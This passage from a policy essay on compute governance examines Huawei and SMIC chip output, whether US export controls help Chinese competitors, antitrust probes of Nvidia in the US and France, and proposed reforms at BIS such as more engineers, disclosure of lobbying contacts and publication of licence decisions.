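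Evidence on Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, suggests that this is roughly the situation. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made without EUV machines. But in June 2025 BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. BIS later approved the sale of more than four times that number of H200-class chips to China. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and some outside estimates of Huawei's output were higher.

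Huawei's output also appears small in Epoch AI's more recent figures, at about a twentieth of Nvidia's between April and June 2026. Huawei can still gain a large share of the Chinese market when Nvidia stops selling there.

Huawei's output matters more for some forms of compute governance than for others. An export control meant to limit China's total computing power can still work while Huawei makes relatively few chips. A worldwide limit on training runs would be at risk at a much lower level of output, since even 200,000 weaker chips might be enough for a very large run.

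Such a limit would work only if China agreed to it. Inspectors would then need to visit SMIC's factories as well as TSMC's, Samsung's and Intel's, which is still a short list. A second centre of chipmaking would therefore weaken controls that the United States imposes on China more than it would weaken rules that both countries accept.

### Do controls speed up foreign competitors?

Nvidia argues that restricting its sales helps Huawei. A game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, which Ansari cites, offers some theoretical support for this. In the model, very strict export controls speed up the rival country's own innovation and very lenient ones are easy to evade, so the best policy is somewhere in between. The model shows how controls could backfire, but not that the American ones are too strict.

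Controls can also speed up a competitor's chip production and still reduce its computing power for years. Suppose Chinese companies make 100,000 chips a year and would import another 900,000 if they could. Domestic production grows by 20% a year without controls and by 50% with a complete ban on imports. Even if imports without the ban stayed at 900,000 a year, China would get fewer chips under the ban for the first six years. In year seven, it would get about 1.7 million with the ban and 1.3 million without it.

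In this example, Nvidia is right that the ban helps its Chinese competitors, and supporters of the ban are right that it limits China's chip supply. Which effect matters more depends partly on whether the next few years of AI development are especially important.

Supporters of controls also reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. In 2014 it set up a national fund to invest in its chip industry, and it discouraged companies from buying the H20 and H200 after Washington allowed the sales. Looser American rules might therefore bring back less demand than Nvidia hopes. Still, many Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips, and the controls gave them a reason to work with Huawei that they might not otherwise have had.

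Nvidia's argument against a ban on chips is strongest when there are no effective controls on chipmaking tools, because Huawei could then make enough chips to supply the customers it gained.

### The investigations of Nvidia

Competition authorities could reduce Nvidia's power more directly. The US Justice Department began investigating the company under Biden and has continued under Trump, according to NDTV. Officials have looked into whether Nvidia pressured its customers and whether it unfairly offered larger allocations of AI chips to those that bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a start-up, in 2025.

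The department is also asking about Nvidia's planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. TechCentral.ie's *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* cites a New York Times report that officials are examining whether Nvidia designed the $17 billion Groq deal to avoid antitrust rules. As part of that deal, Nvidia hired Groq's founder and several other executives. The government could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the whole deal.

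The antitrust investigation began years before the scandal and did not result from it, though Semafor reported on the investigation hours after Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026. It is also separate from the criminal investigations into chip smuggling. Prosecutors in those cases have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, not a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*.

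France may be closer to a decision. French officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023, and in July 2026 the competition authority's head of investigations said the case was nearing its end, according to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*. The authority would next either formally accuse Nvidia or close the case, but neither step was publicly known by early December.

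If the authority finds that Nvidia abused a dominant position, it can order changes in the company's behaviour or impose a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, according to The Next Web's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*. At the rate Nvidia was earning in late 2025, the maximum fine would be almost $23 billion. But such cases often take a year or more after the formal accusation.

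In *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, Kirkwood (2025) asks whether governments will drop these cases because they need Nvidia's chips for their own AI projects. Kirkwood writes that China dropped its investigation of Nvidia after trade agreements with the United States.

France has a similar conflict of interest. In October 2026 Nvidia announced plans to invest in several companies, including the French medical-booking service Doctolib, and said it was raising its investment in Europe to nearly $10 billion (Таралеж, *Франция търси технологична независимост с помощта на Nvidia*). But a year after Kirkwood wrote, neither France nor the United States had announced that it was dropping its case. In December France also hosted a G7 summit on competition in the key inputs to AI (Autorité de la concurrence, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into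 Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### What antitrust can reach

Akimitsu argues that antitrust is weakest where the AI supply chain is most concentrated. American authorities can review mergers between cloud companies or AI developers. But many of the most concentrated steps are abroad or under state control, and no merger review can create a second maker of EUV machines. Akimitsu concludes that governments must use export controls and industrial policy for those steps instead.

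The preprint's figures include an important exception, the market for AI accelerators, where Nvidia has a share of about 86%. That share alone contributes almost 7,400 to the HHI, which is not far below the value for advanced packaging, and Nvidia is an American company that the Justice Department can take to court.

American antitrust law can also apply to foreign companies. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices and agreed to pay fines of $300 million and $185 million. They now make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips.

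Akimitsu's conclusion is stronger for lithography. A monopoly is generally legal if a company wins it with a better product, and no court, whatever its jurisdiction, could quickly give another company the knowledge to build ASML's machines. A court could stop ASML from abusing its position, but buyers would still have only one supplier.

A successful antitrust case against Nvidia might do little to its market share. But if a court stopped the company from using chip allocations to reward or punish customers, Microsoft and Amazon would have less to fear from supporting a bill that Nvidia opposed. Antitrust law would not stop Nvidia from lobbying, because American courts generally protect genuine attempts to influence the government, even by competitors acting together.

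### More engineers at BIS

Other reforms would leave the market as it is and try to make officials less dependent on the companies they regulate. For example, BIS could hire more technical staff to check what companies say about their chips and their foreign competitors.

The computer export limits provide the best evidence for this. In 2001 the Commerce Department accepted an industry forecast without checking it, which it said it lacked the resources to do. GAO later contacted the manufacturers and found that the forecast was wrong. A small team of engineers could probably have done the same before the government raised the limit.

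Better staffing at BIS would also reduce the dependence on industry expertise that worried Groll and O'Halloran. A hundred engineers at $250,000 each would cost $25 million a year, about what Nvidia took in every hour in late 2025. BIS might have trouble keeping them, though, since Nvidia could pay much more.

Extra staff would help most with technical details such as performance thresholds. More staff might have made little difference to the H200 decision, because Trump and Huang negotiated some of the most important terms personally.

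### Disclosing contacts with officials

Congress could require BIS to publish a record of each private conversation it has with a company about a rule, licence or investigation. This would fill some gaps in current lobbying reports. For many pending decisions, the Federal Communications Commission already requires people who lobby it privately to file a summary of what they said.

One case shows what such a record might add. According to NDTV Profit, the New York Times reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had contacted Commerce Department investigators in August 2025 to ask about their investigation of Megaspeed. The Justice Department later took over the case, but the Times found no evidence that Nvidia had influenced the outcome.

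A contact record would have let Congress ask about the call more than a year earlier, although a record of an active investigation might have to stay confidential until the investigation ended. The record would not have shown whether the call changed anything. Disclosure could expose improper pressure and protect officials from unfair suspicion, but the Megaspeed case does not show that it would reduce a company's influence.

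Companies might also take their most sensitive requests to the White House if the disclosure rule covered only BIS. Publicity may not be enough either, since it did not prevent the H200 approval.

### Publishing licence decisions

BIS could also publish how many chips it allows each company to sell, to whom and on what conditions. Export law generally keeps this information confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials are applying a rule strictly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's release of licensing records in November 2026 let journalists see how many chips BIS had approved and for whom.

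The release also showed how readers can misunderstand licensing data, since Senator Elizabeth Warren apparently mistook the approvals for actual sales. BIS would need to publish shipments alongside approvals to avoid this. Delaying publication by a few months and leaving out prices would address some of the industry's concerns about revealing business secrets to competitors.

Of the three reforms, publication has the most direct evidence from AI chips. That evidence shows that publication informs people, but not that it makes licensing stricter. GAO published its criticism of the computer limits in 2002, after the president had announced the higher limit, and the law did not require him to lower it.
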